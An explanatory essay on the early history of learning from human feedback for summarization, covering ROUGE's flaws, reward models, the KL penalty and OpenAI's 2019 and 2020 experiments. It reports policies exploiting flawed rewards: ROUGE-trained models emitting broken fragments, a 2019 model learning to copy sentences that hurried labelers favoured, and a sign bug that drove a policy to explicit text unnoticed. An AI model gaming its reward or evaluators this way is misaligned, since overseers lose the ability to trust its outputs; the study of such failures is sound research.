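# Summarization as the first large test of learning from human feedback

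## Training on human judgments, and why summaries came first

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) then adjusts the first model so that the second model scores its outputs highly. Companies now routinely use RLHF to build chat assistants, but its first large test on language models was on a more modest task, summarizing text. Most of the researchers who ran that test worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and they published the main results between 2019 and 2022.

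A summary is a short text that keeps the most important information from a longer one. A program can make one by copying out the important sentences (extraction) or by putting the content into new words (abstraction). OpenAI's summarizers were language models, which are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. They write by repeating this prediction, one token at a time.

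### Imitation and word counts

Before these experiments, summarization models usually learned by imitation. Researchers collected documents with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, and trained the model to make the words of each reference as probable as possible. One such dataset, CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM), pairs news articles with highlights that the articles' authors wrote. Another, TL;DR, pairs about 3 million posts from the discussion site Reddit with the one- or two-line summaries that posters added under the label "too long; didn't read".

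Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Suppose the reference reads "she sold the car in May", and the model, having got as far as "she sold the", gives "car" a probability of 0.4. The penalty for that word is −log 0.4, about 0.92, whether the remaining probability went to "vehicle" or to "house". With unlimited data and a perfect fit this would hardly matter, since the model would write just as the people who wrote the references did. Real models fall short of that, and the objective doesn't steer them toward the less important errors.

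Stiennon's group had two further objections to training by imitation. It rewards a model for reproducing bad human summaries as well as good ones, and Reddit has many bad ones. Also, the model always continues a human's text in training but continues its own in use, so an early mistake can lead it to write sentences unlike any it was trained on. OpenAI added in its announcement of the paper that a model trained to predict what a person would say may make up facts when it is unsure.

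Researchers usually scored the finished summaries with ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts the single words a summary shares with its reference, ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence. If the reference is "a teacher stopped the gunman", the false summary "the gunman stopped a teacher" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 of 1.0 because it contains all five words. "An instructor subdued the shooter" has the right meaning but gets 0.2 because it shares only the word "the". The false summary also scores higher on ROUGE-2, with 0.5 against zero for the true one.

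A real example comes close to this artificial one. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019), a critique from researchers at the software company Salesforce, includes an article about a high school teacher who tackled a student after the student opened fire. In one model's summary, the teacher opened fire. The researchers checked 200 summaries from abstractive models by hand and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them. The standard evaluation had no check for such errors.

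The same researchers asked people to rate the output of 13 systems on 100 CNN/DM articles, with five judges per summary, and compared the ratings with ROUGE scores. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings was between 0.06 and 0.08 for each of four qualities: relevance, consistency with the source, fluency and coherence. Adding more reference summaries weakened the correlation.

Other studies found closer agreement between ROUGE and human judgment. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) reported that ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.78 with human evaluation when comparing whole systems, but only 0.40 for individual summaries. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) helps reconcile the figures. The systems in such tests often differ a great deal in quality, and ROUGE can distinguish a poor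 system from a good one. But researchers mostly used it to argue that a new system was slightly better than the last, and the average gain claimed on CNN/DM was about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on the 100-point scale common in the field. For pairs of systems that close together, Deutsch and colleagues estimated that the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was near zero.

The references are part of the problem. Kryściński and colleagues had five annotators mark the important sentences in news articles that averaged about 17 sentences. On average, three or more of the five agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. A single reference is therefore one of many defensible selections, and a summarizer loses points for making a different one. Journalists also put the main points of a news article first. The lead-3 baseline, which copies the first three sentences of the article, scored 40.24 on ROUGE-1,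 while the best of the 13 systems scored 41.59.

Once models write better summaries than the human-written references, closeness to a reference is no longer a sensible target. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries without knowing their origin, and typically scored those by large language models higher than the human ones. Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge, which introduces another bias. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), nearly every judge model increasingly favoured machine-written summaries over human ones as the wording of the two diverged.

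### Comparisons, a reward model and a policy

The alternative is to ask people which summaries are good and train on their answers. Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to increase ROUGE scores directly, and the same methods work with a reward based on human judgments.

Training on human judgments begins with collecting comparisons. A person hired as a labeler reads a text and several summaries of it and picks the best. Stiennon's group showed two summaries at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first of the OpenAI papers on language, used four, because reading the text is the slow part and a labeler who has read it may as well judge more than two. Ziegler's team had first tried asking for absolute scores, but people found it hard to give consistent ones.

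The second step is to fit a reward model to those choices. This is a language model whose last layer the researchers have replaced, so that it takes a text and a summary and returns a single number, r. For each comparison, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity σ(r_preferred − r_other) is the model's predicted chance that a person would choose the summary that the labeler did in fact choose, and the loss is small when that chance is high. Stiennon and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, in the text and again in their diagram. Anyone who minimized the printed version would get a reward model that prefers whatever people rejected. It is a slip of notation, and Ziegler and colleagues have the same one in their four-way version.

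If the reward model gives one summary 2.0 and another 1.0, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring summary σ(1), or 73%, of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler agrees and 1.31 if the labeler picks the other summary, in which case training will narrow the gap or reverse it. A gap of 3 predicts 95%, and the loss is 3.05 if the labeler disagrees, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. The researchers therefore set the zero point by hand afterwards. In the 2020 work, they set it so that the reference summaries average zero.

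In the last step, the summarizer, which the literature calls the policy, trains against the reward model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of choices that led to better scores than expected, while keeping each update small. The reward model scores only complete summaries, so PPO needs many attempts to estimate which words improved the score. Ziegler and colleagues ran about 2 million attempts per policy, and their summarization models used 60,000 human judgments. Paying people to judge all 2 million summaries would have been too expensive, so the reward model scored them instead.

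The policy does not receive the reward model's score as it stands. What it maximizes is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the text, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that summary, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. In 2019 the starting model was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, usually without any training on reference summaries. In 2020 it was a supervised baseline, a model already trained to imitate them. β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the whole term is called the KL penalty.

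The KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy trying varied summaries instead of settling on one formula that happens to score well. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of summary the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores mean little for text unlike anything the labelers judged.

With β = 0.05, a summary whose log ratio is 20 nats loses 1 point of reward. A log ratio of 20 nats means the policy is e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as the starting model to write that exact summary. Over 40 tokens, this averages half a nat per token, which makes each token about 1.65 times as likely. After the penalty, a summary that scores 2.0 is level with one that scores 1.0 and that both models are equally likely to write. As in the earlier example, a 1-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference.

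If training ran to perfection, the policy would maximize the average of R by giving each summary a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β). If the starting model found two summaries equally likely, a one-point advantage in reward would then make one more likely than the other by a factor of e^(1/0.05), which is again e^20. So if the policy finds a type of summary that the reward model overrates by a full point, training at this setting will strongly favor it, and the penalty will slow that shift but not prevent it.

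### Robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the procedure on simulated robots and Atari games, before it was applied to text. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores.

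With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks, although the latter had access to the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the standard algorithm because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, which the game's score did not. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 of their own comparisons, made in less than an hour. People can easily recognize a backflip, but it is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards one.

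The pairwise loss also comes from this paper. Christiano and colleagues took it from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and they compare it to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win. They also assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a preference never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward. The formula in the 2020 summarization paper doesn't include this assumption.

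When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their human comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. Their behaviour had changed during training, and nobody had judged the new behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with language models and kept collecting judgments while the policy trained. Stiennon's group alternated between collecting large batches of human judgments and retraining.

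### Why summaries

Games and simulated robots come with a ready-made score, so it is easy to check whether learning from human feedback works there, but not whether it is needed. Summaries have no such score. Stiennon's group chose summarization because it has a long history in language research and because they thought its quality was hard to quantify without human judgment. For example, when they compared pairs of summaries from their supervised models, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one labelers preferred about 57% of the time. For pairs from the models they had trained on human feedback, that fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

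Summaries are also quick to check. The 2020 summaries ran to fewer than 48 tokens, and a reader who suspects an error can look at the original post. Stiennon's group called such mistakes "fairly low-risk and easy to spot" and gave this as a reason to practise on them early, since they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous errors.

Researchers also wanted to work with language. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which announced the Ziegler paper, describes the goal as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". People express most of what they value in words. The methods then proposed for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors also relied on language. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that take on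 parts of it. Neither can work unless a model can learn from human judgments of text. OpenAI returned to this aim in 2021, when it divided books into pieces so that people could judge summaries of whole books they had not read. The timing also helped, because large pretrained language models had just become available. A reward model built from one starts with substantial knowledge of English, which it could not have learned from 60,000 comparisons alone.

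These reasons conflict a little. A task with no agreed measure of quality is a good test of learning from people, but it also leaves no correct answers to check their judgments against. The 2019 paper reports that its authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%. "Easy to spot" also assumes that labelers take the trouble to look. In 2019, labelers working quickly appear to have treated copied sentences as a sign of accuracy, and the model trained on their judgments learned to copy.

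The 2020 team responded by making its own judgment the standard, and it trained and monitored its labelers until they agreed with the researchers. This is defensible for summaries. OpenAI called what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward", and said that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard. Summarization was too subjective for ROUGE to measure well, but uncontroversial enough for a handful of researchers to settle what counted as good. Few of the tasks that people now give to chat assistants meet both conditions.

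## 2019: a model rewarded by people learns to copy

One of the groups that used reinforcement learning to train summarizers on ROUGE also asked people to read the summaries, and they disliked the ones with the highest scores.

### Training on the automatic score

Imitation training can't optimize ROUGE directly. ROUGE scores a finished summary, and a tiny change in the model's probabilities usually doesn't change the score, so ordinary training has no useful gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used it on CNN/DM articles in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. For each article, their model wrote one summary by taking the most probable word at every step and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Training made the words of the random summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L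 score and less probable if it had the lower one.

This raised ROUGE-1 from 38.30 for the imitation model to 41.16. The team picked 100 articles and had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rate each summary from 1 to 10. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. The main fault was that summaries ended in a string of broken sentences. A summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts sensibly and finishes with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article, which was easier to read but partly invented, scored 41.58. Presumably the stray words matched the reference often enough to raise the score overall.

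The researchers' remedy was to train on both objectives at once:

L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

L_rl is the loss that rewards high ROUGE scores, L_ml is the imitation loss, and γ, set to 0.9984, mostly corrects for the different sizes of the two. The mixed model had a lower ROUGE-1 score (39.87) than the model trained on ROUGE alone, but the best human ratings of the three, with 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. The reward was as flawed as before, but the imitation loss kept the model close to normal English while it was trained on that reward, much as the KL penalty does in OpenAI's experiments.

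### A reward from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, replaced the reward itself. They used existing human ratings of summaries for 500 CNN/DM articles. Each article had five summaries, four by machines and one by a person, and five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1. The researchers counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and ranked among the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 rated good met this standard, and ROUGE-1 identified only 43% of those that did.

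Their reward model used BERT, a language model from Google that turns text into lists of numbers. With only 2,500 summaries to learn from, they left BERT unchanged and trained a small network on top of it to score an article and summary together. They tried predicting the ratings directly, and they tried predicting which of two summaries had the higher rating, using OpenAI's formula for comparing pairs. The pairwise version did slightly better. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings, against 0.290 for ROUGE-1, and 56% of the summaries it picked out as good had high human ratings.

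Böhm and colleagues then trained two kinds of summarizer on this reward. The first extracted sentences, and five people gave its summaries of 30 articles an average rating of 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3. Two extractive systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66, and the lower-rated one had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. The second summarizer extracted sentences and then rephrased them. This was the better experiment because only the reward changed, although it had just three raters and 20 articles. The average rating rose from 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward to 2.20 with the learned one. Raters preferred the learned-reward summary for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-reward summary for 15%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2.

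The paper's subtitle, "Learning to Summarise Without References", is true of the reward, but the rephrasing component had learned from reference summaries in the usual way. The researchers also pushed the extractive system towards lead-3 by giving it a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it chose. They set that figure by hand after reading the system's output under several different bonuses.

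The rephrased summaries also contained errors. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather had turned up late for a workout. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Raters scored the rephrased summaries lower than the extracted ones, though in a separate test with different instructions.

### OpenAI's first experiments with language

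Ziegler and colleagues were working at the same time on a larger scale. They started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They also used GPT-2 for the reward model, training the whole network instead of only a small addition. The labelers worked for Scale AI, a company that sells human labeling.

The team began with two tasks that did not involve summaries. The model saw a passage from a novel, 32 to 64 tokens long, and continued it for up to 24 more tokens. In one task, labelers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations, and in the other the most vividly descriptive. With only 5,000 comparisons per task, labelers preferred the new model to plain GPT-2 for 88% of passages on the first task and 86% on the second. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. On the first task, the model also beat one trained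 using an automatic classifier of product reviews, by 77% to 23%. The classifier could detect a favorable review, but people apparently meant something else by a happy story.

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Hugging Face, 2023) reports a reimplementation of OpenAI's code that closely matched the original learning curves on these two tasks. It used similar data as a substitute because part of OpenAI's was corrupt or lost. The reimplementation did not cover the summarization experiments, and OpenAI's public code covers only a smaller model and omits the label-collection method used for its best summarizers.

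Each main summarization model was trained with 60,000 comparisons. The input was a Reddit post or news article, cut to 500 tokens and followed by "TL;DR:", and the model replied with up to 75 tokens. The model trained only on feedback did not learn from the reference summaries. Under the labelers' short instructions for Reddit, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. For news articles, the instructions also ruled out quotations that didn't appear word for word in the article. The instructions did not discourage copying. Labelers could also study about 100 comparisons made by the researchers.

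### Collecting labels while the model learns

Ziegler's team collected labels during training to keep the reward model up to date as the policy's summaries changed. It called this online collection. The offline alternative was to collect every label at the start.

The number of labels the system needed before the nth training summary was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels at the outset, N is the final total and 2,000,000 is the number of summaries the policy writes in training. Halfway through, 1 − n/2,000,000 is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and so 75% of the labels beyond the first N₀ must be in. The schedule asks for more labels early on and fewer towards the end. If the labelers fell behind it, training paused. The team fitted the reward model before training began and then refitted it 19 times, each time starting again from GPT-2 and passing once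 through all the labels so far. According to OpenAI, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the summaries.

It is hard to say how much online data collection helped. The paper's introduction reports that labelers preferred the online model to the offline one 71% of the time on TL;DR, but the results table gives 64%, with 65% on CNN/DM. The table is the safer source because all its comparisons used the same procedure, with 1,024 texts and a majority vote of three labelers on each. Both figures in the table favour online collection, but each comes from one pair of training runs, and the researchers noted that separate runs vary considerably. The model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on TL;DR, and it narrowly lost to the one trained on 15,000 on CNN/DM. Unless extra labels do harm, variation between runs must be large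 enough to produce such results.

### Preferred to the human summaries

Labelers preferred the 60,000-label model's summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred them to the summaries of the supervised baseline, which was trained only to imitate references, on 97% and 80%. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text (lead-3) to the model's summary on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

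The model copied most of its summary sentences from the source, 71% on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DM. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for TL;DR and the second for CNN/DM. The copying rates are calculated from the figures for new sentences in OpenAI's announcement. The researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset.

| Summaries from | Sentences copied whole | Accurate, out of 30 | Labelers preferred the feedback-only model |
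|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Imitation (supervised baseline) | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Imitation, then feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Feedback only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| People (references) | 1% / 3% | – | 96% / 84% |
| Lead-3 | all | – | 45% / 40% |

One of the Reddit posts printed in the paper is a long tribute to the musician Emma Blackery. The poster summarized it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The model skipped the post's opening line, which explains why the poster put it on Reddit, and copied the next four sentences, leaving out one word.

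Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they copied text but usually skipped openings such as greetings and labels. On Reddit, the model copied the post's first three words to start its summary 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word like "hi" or "okay". On CNN/DM, the rate fell from 77.6% to 1.4% when the article started with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". But plain GPT-2 almost never copied these openings either, so the researchers conceded that they could not credit the reward model with any skill beyond rewarding copies.

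Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The feedback-only model was accurate on 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles, while the supervised baseline was accurate on 8 and 19. With samples of 30, the true rates are uncertain, but the gap between 26 and 8 is far too large to be due to chance. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined separate sentences into claims the text didn't support.

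The model trained to imitate reference summaries before it learned from feedback had the best ROUGE scores, and on CNN/DM it copied fewer than a third of its sentences. Labelers still preferred lead-3 to it on 75% of posts and 85% of articles. It is not clear why it copied so much less than the model trained only on feedback. Their starting points, the supervised baseline and plain GPT-2, both copied rarely, and the baseline copied more on news articles, so how often they copied before feedback training can't explain the difference.

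### Why the labelers chose copies

Ziegler's team offered two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize false statements but not copied ones. Plain GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences, and because the copies were true, labelers chose them and training made copying more common. A rare habit can spread quickly this way because each comparison shows four summaries. If each summary has three sentences and copied sentences are spread randomly among the summaries, at least one appears in about a third of the Reddit comparisons and two thirds of the news comparisons.

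This explains most of the table. Labelers who cared about truth would prefer a copying model to one that is wrong most of the time. They would also prefer lead-3, since whole sentences from the opening of a text are nearly always faithful to it. But OpenAI said its researchers disagreed with the labelers about the human references, which the researchers found accurate and better at capturing the overall message. If the references were accurate, a concern for accuracy can't explain why the labelers rejected them on 84% of articles.

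The other explanation is that labelers used copying as a shortcut. Finding a matching sentence takes seconds, while checking whether a paraphrase is faithful requires reading the text and thinking about it. Labelers in a hurry could follow a rule that OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it". They would then reject the reference summaries, which people wrote in their own words, and prefer lead-3 to everything else.

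The researchers inferred from the results that labelers checked for copying, but nobody timed the labelers or asked them how they chose. It is also unclear why labelers preferred lead-3. On news articles, the model copied 98% of its sentences, so a labeler who only checked for copying would have seen almost no difference between its summaries and lead-3's. Yet labelers chose lead-3 for 60% of the 1,024 articles, a margin too large to be chance. Perhaps they recognized that journalists put the main points first, in which case they were judging content, or perhaps they found the opening of the article the quickest place to look for a match.

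Some of the labelers' choices may also have been fair, such as preferring four real sentences about Emma Blackery to "gud yes very love magic". Reddit references are often short and careless, and the model's summaries ran to as many as 75 tokens, so labelers may have preferred them for saying more. The researchers did not separate the effect of length from that of copying in these comparisons. News references are better, so the 84% figure for news is stronger evidence for the shortcut than the 96% figure for Reddit.

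The agreement rates are also what we would expect if labelers shared a way of judging summaries that the researchers didn't. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of the comparisons to five labelers each, and two of the researchers also answered 100 of these per task. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same one of the four 46% of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38% of the time, and two researchers 61% of the time. On the sentiment task, by contrast, labelers agreed with researchers more often (44%) than with one another (38%).

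The evidence is suggestive at best. The margins of error on the rates involving researchers are 5 points, and all the summaries in the sample came from plain GPT-2, which seldom copied. The paper gives no rates for news articles, where the model copied most. It also contradicts itself on these numbers. The main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR as the rates at which the authors agreed with the labelers, which hides the pattern. The table gives the same figures as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The table is probably right, because it appears in the appendix that describes how the team made the estimates.

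Scale's quality control was poorly suited to catching freelancers who chose copies as a shortcut. A few trusted labelers first answered a large set of comparisons, and Scale kept the ones on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the freelancers' work and dropped anyone who did badly on them. The test items all came from plain GPT-2, so they contained few copies and became distinguishable from the real work as the policy changed. A freelancer could therefore do well on the tests while choosing copies everywhere else. Scale sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own, but not systematically.

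The researchers blamed data quality for the disappointing summaries, but the instructions were also partly responsible. They emphasized accuracy and usefulness, and a copied sentence often has both. An instruction to prefer summaries in fresh words might have discouraged copying, but it would probably have made the summaries less accurate, given how badly these models paraphrased.

Whichever explanation is right, the 96% figure is weaker evidence of summary quality than it appears, because the final evaluation used workers from the same company, with the same instructions, as the training did. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because it can confirm that the model has learned what labelers choose but not that labelers choose good summaries. The main check that didn't rely on these labelers was the researchers' own reading of 30 texts per dataset.

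### The reversed sign

On the sentiment task, the policy was supposed to maximize r − β log(π/ρ), the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what labelers liked least.

If a programmer flips the sign of the whole expression, the policy maximizes −r + β log(π/ρ). This rewards it for drifting away from natural language, so it should produce nonsense. The penalty matters even when the sign is correct. When Ziegler's team removed it in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the policy wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the scorer rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

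The bug did something worse than produce nonsense, because it reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well. Ziegler and colleagues don't write out the resulting formula, and a reader might expect a reversed penalty to reward gibberish. Their account makes sense if the penalty changed sign inside the expression and the whole expression then changed sign again:

−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The two reversals canceled out for the penalty but not for the reward, so the policy was trained to get the lowest scores it could while the penalty kept its English fluent.

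The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its mood was happy. The reward model learned this and gave such text its lowest scores. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line, so that a labeler who notices something wrong could halt training.

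In a later forum thread, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, people argued over whether the same mistake could be disastrous in a much more capable system. One participant replied that someone would notice and turn the system off, as had happened at OpenAI. But nobody at OpenAI noticed until the run was over. The labelers read the output as it got worse but had no means of stopping the run.

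### Lessons for the next attempt

Ziegler's team concluded that online collection had been more trouble than it was worth. One system gathered labels, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so a bug in any of these could ruin the whole run. To fix a bug, the researchers often had to switch to offline collection and then back again. Labels also had to return quickly, which left Scale little time to check them. By the time it identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model.

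They proposed working in batches instead. Researchers would collect a large set of labels on the current policy's summaries, fit a reward model, hold it fixed while the policy trains, and then collect another set from the new policy. The reward model would still be trained on fresh summaries, though less often, and people would have days instead of minutes to check the labels. Refitting the reward model from scratch each time takes little compute because human labels are scarce. Researchers could also choose which summaries to send to labelers, such as those whose predicted rewards are least certain.

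The team also tried having the reward model and the policy share one network, hoping the reward model would grow stronger along with the policy and be harder to exploit. This failed because the reward model had far fewer training examples than the policy, and it memorized them when given enough passes through its data to keep up.

The last problem was that labelers had to compare summaries with different faults. One may be accurate but miss the point, while another may be complete but clumsy. Honest people disagree about which fault is worse, so it is hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities. The team had first tried absolute scores from 1 to 10, which worked even worse. Most scores fell around 7 and 8, so a labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, and people's standards shifted as the policy changed.

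Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two labelers might disagree about which fault matters most but still agree that both faults are real. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues still used comparisons between summaries.

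## 2020: Reddit summaries that people preferred to human-written ones

In September 2020, Stiennon and colleagues published OpenAI's second attempt. Six of the nine authors had worked on the 2019 paper, and they attributed its models' copying to a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the labelers rewarded. They changed the texts, the models, and how they worked with labelers. Labelers preferred the largest new model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own about 70% of the time, and this time the model did not copy its summaries whole from the posts.

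### Reddit instead of the news

The 2019 models learned from both Reddit posts and news articles. Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit because copying works too well on news, whereas simple copying programs did badly on Reddit posts. Their labelers rated summaries of CNN/DM articles from 1 to 7. Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, averaged 6.23, while the human-written references averaged 5.54. T5, a Google language model trained on those references, scored 5.92 while copying heavily. A model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore score lower than lead-3.

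The team checked whether the labelers were mistaken in rating lead-3 above the references. Lead-3's summaries were about 50% longer, but it still scored slightly higher after a correction for length, at 5.68. The researchers then read a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler rated lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the reference, while only 7 favored the reference by that much. Of the 20 losing references, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it.

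These faults probably come from how the dataset was made. Its references are the "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

This casts some doubt on the 2019 view of OpenAI's researchers, who thought the references were accurate and suspected the labelers of rejecting them because they weren't copies. Some of those rejections may have been fair. But the 20 references were the worst cases in the sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often references fail. Leaving them out would have narrowed the 0.69-point gap between lead-3 and the references by about 0.5 points.

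The team started with about 3 million Reddit posts. It removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and kept only top-level posts from 29 forums that a general reader could follow. It also dropped posts over 512 tokens, follow-ups to earlier posts, and posts on subjects such as suicide. The team used the remaining 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which doesn't require reference summaries.

Supervised training does need reference summaries, so the team kept only posts whose own summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, which left 123,169. This filter would have excluded the poster's summary of the Emma Blackery tribute in the 2019 paper. Summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and the lower limit also ensured that enough references were as long as the model's summaries for a fair comparison. The team set aside about 5% of the posts for testing. Roughly two thirds of the final dataset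 is about relationships, which is a narrow subject for a general test of summarization.

### Training the labelers

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they would not earn more by rushing.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few labelers, then wrote instructions for the rest. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labelers could later ask questions in a shared chat room and at office hours, and the researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. The researchers fired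 the weakest performers.

Labelers now also read the summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Then they read the post and marked, on a 9-point scale, which summary was better and how confident they were. Stiennon and colleagues added the first step because someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. It probably also made the suspected 2019 shortcut harder, since labelers had to work out what the summaries meant before they could search the post for matching sentences.

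The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The published excerpt has no rule against copying.

The new project collected labels in batches, as Ziegler's team had recommended. The researchers trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then. They had no systematic plan for which summaries to compare, and said a simpler procedure could probably reproduce their results.

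The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. The team reports that about 63% of them were between summaries from supervised models, or between one of those and a reference summary. Fewer than a quarter included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the reward model learned mostly from text that no such policy had written.

To check the labelers' choices, the researchers compared them with their own on summaries from the smaller supervised baseline. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Guessing would give 50%. In 2019, when there were four summaries to choose from, labelers had agreed with researchers 38% of the time, and researchers with each other 61%. That gap had disappeared by 2020, and the labelers' slightly higher rate is within the margin of error. Across the whole training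 set, labelers and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about whether accuracy or coverage mattered more. In one post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It conveys the general situation, but she never quite expresses the first of these doubts. The other summary mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three the accurate one.

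Asking three labelers and taking the majority answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one judgment per comparison so that it could label more comparisons. Throwing out the less confident judgments, or the work of labelers who agreed less with the researchers, generally made the reward model worse.

### Bigger models that start by imitating

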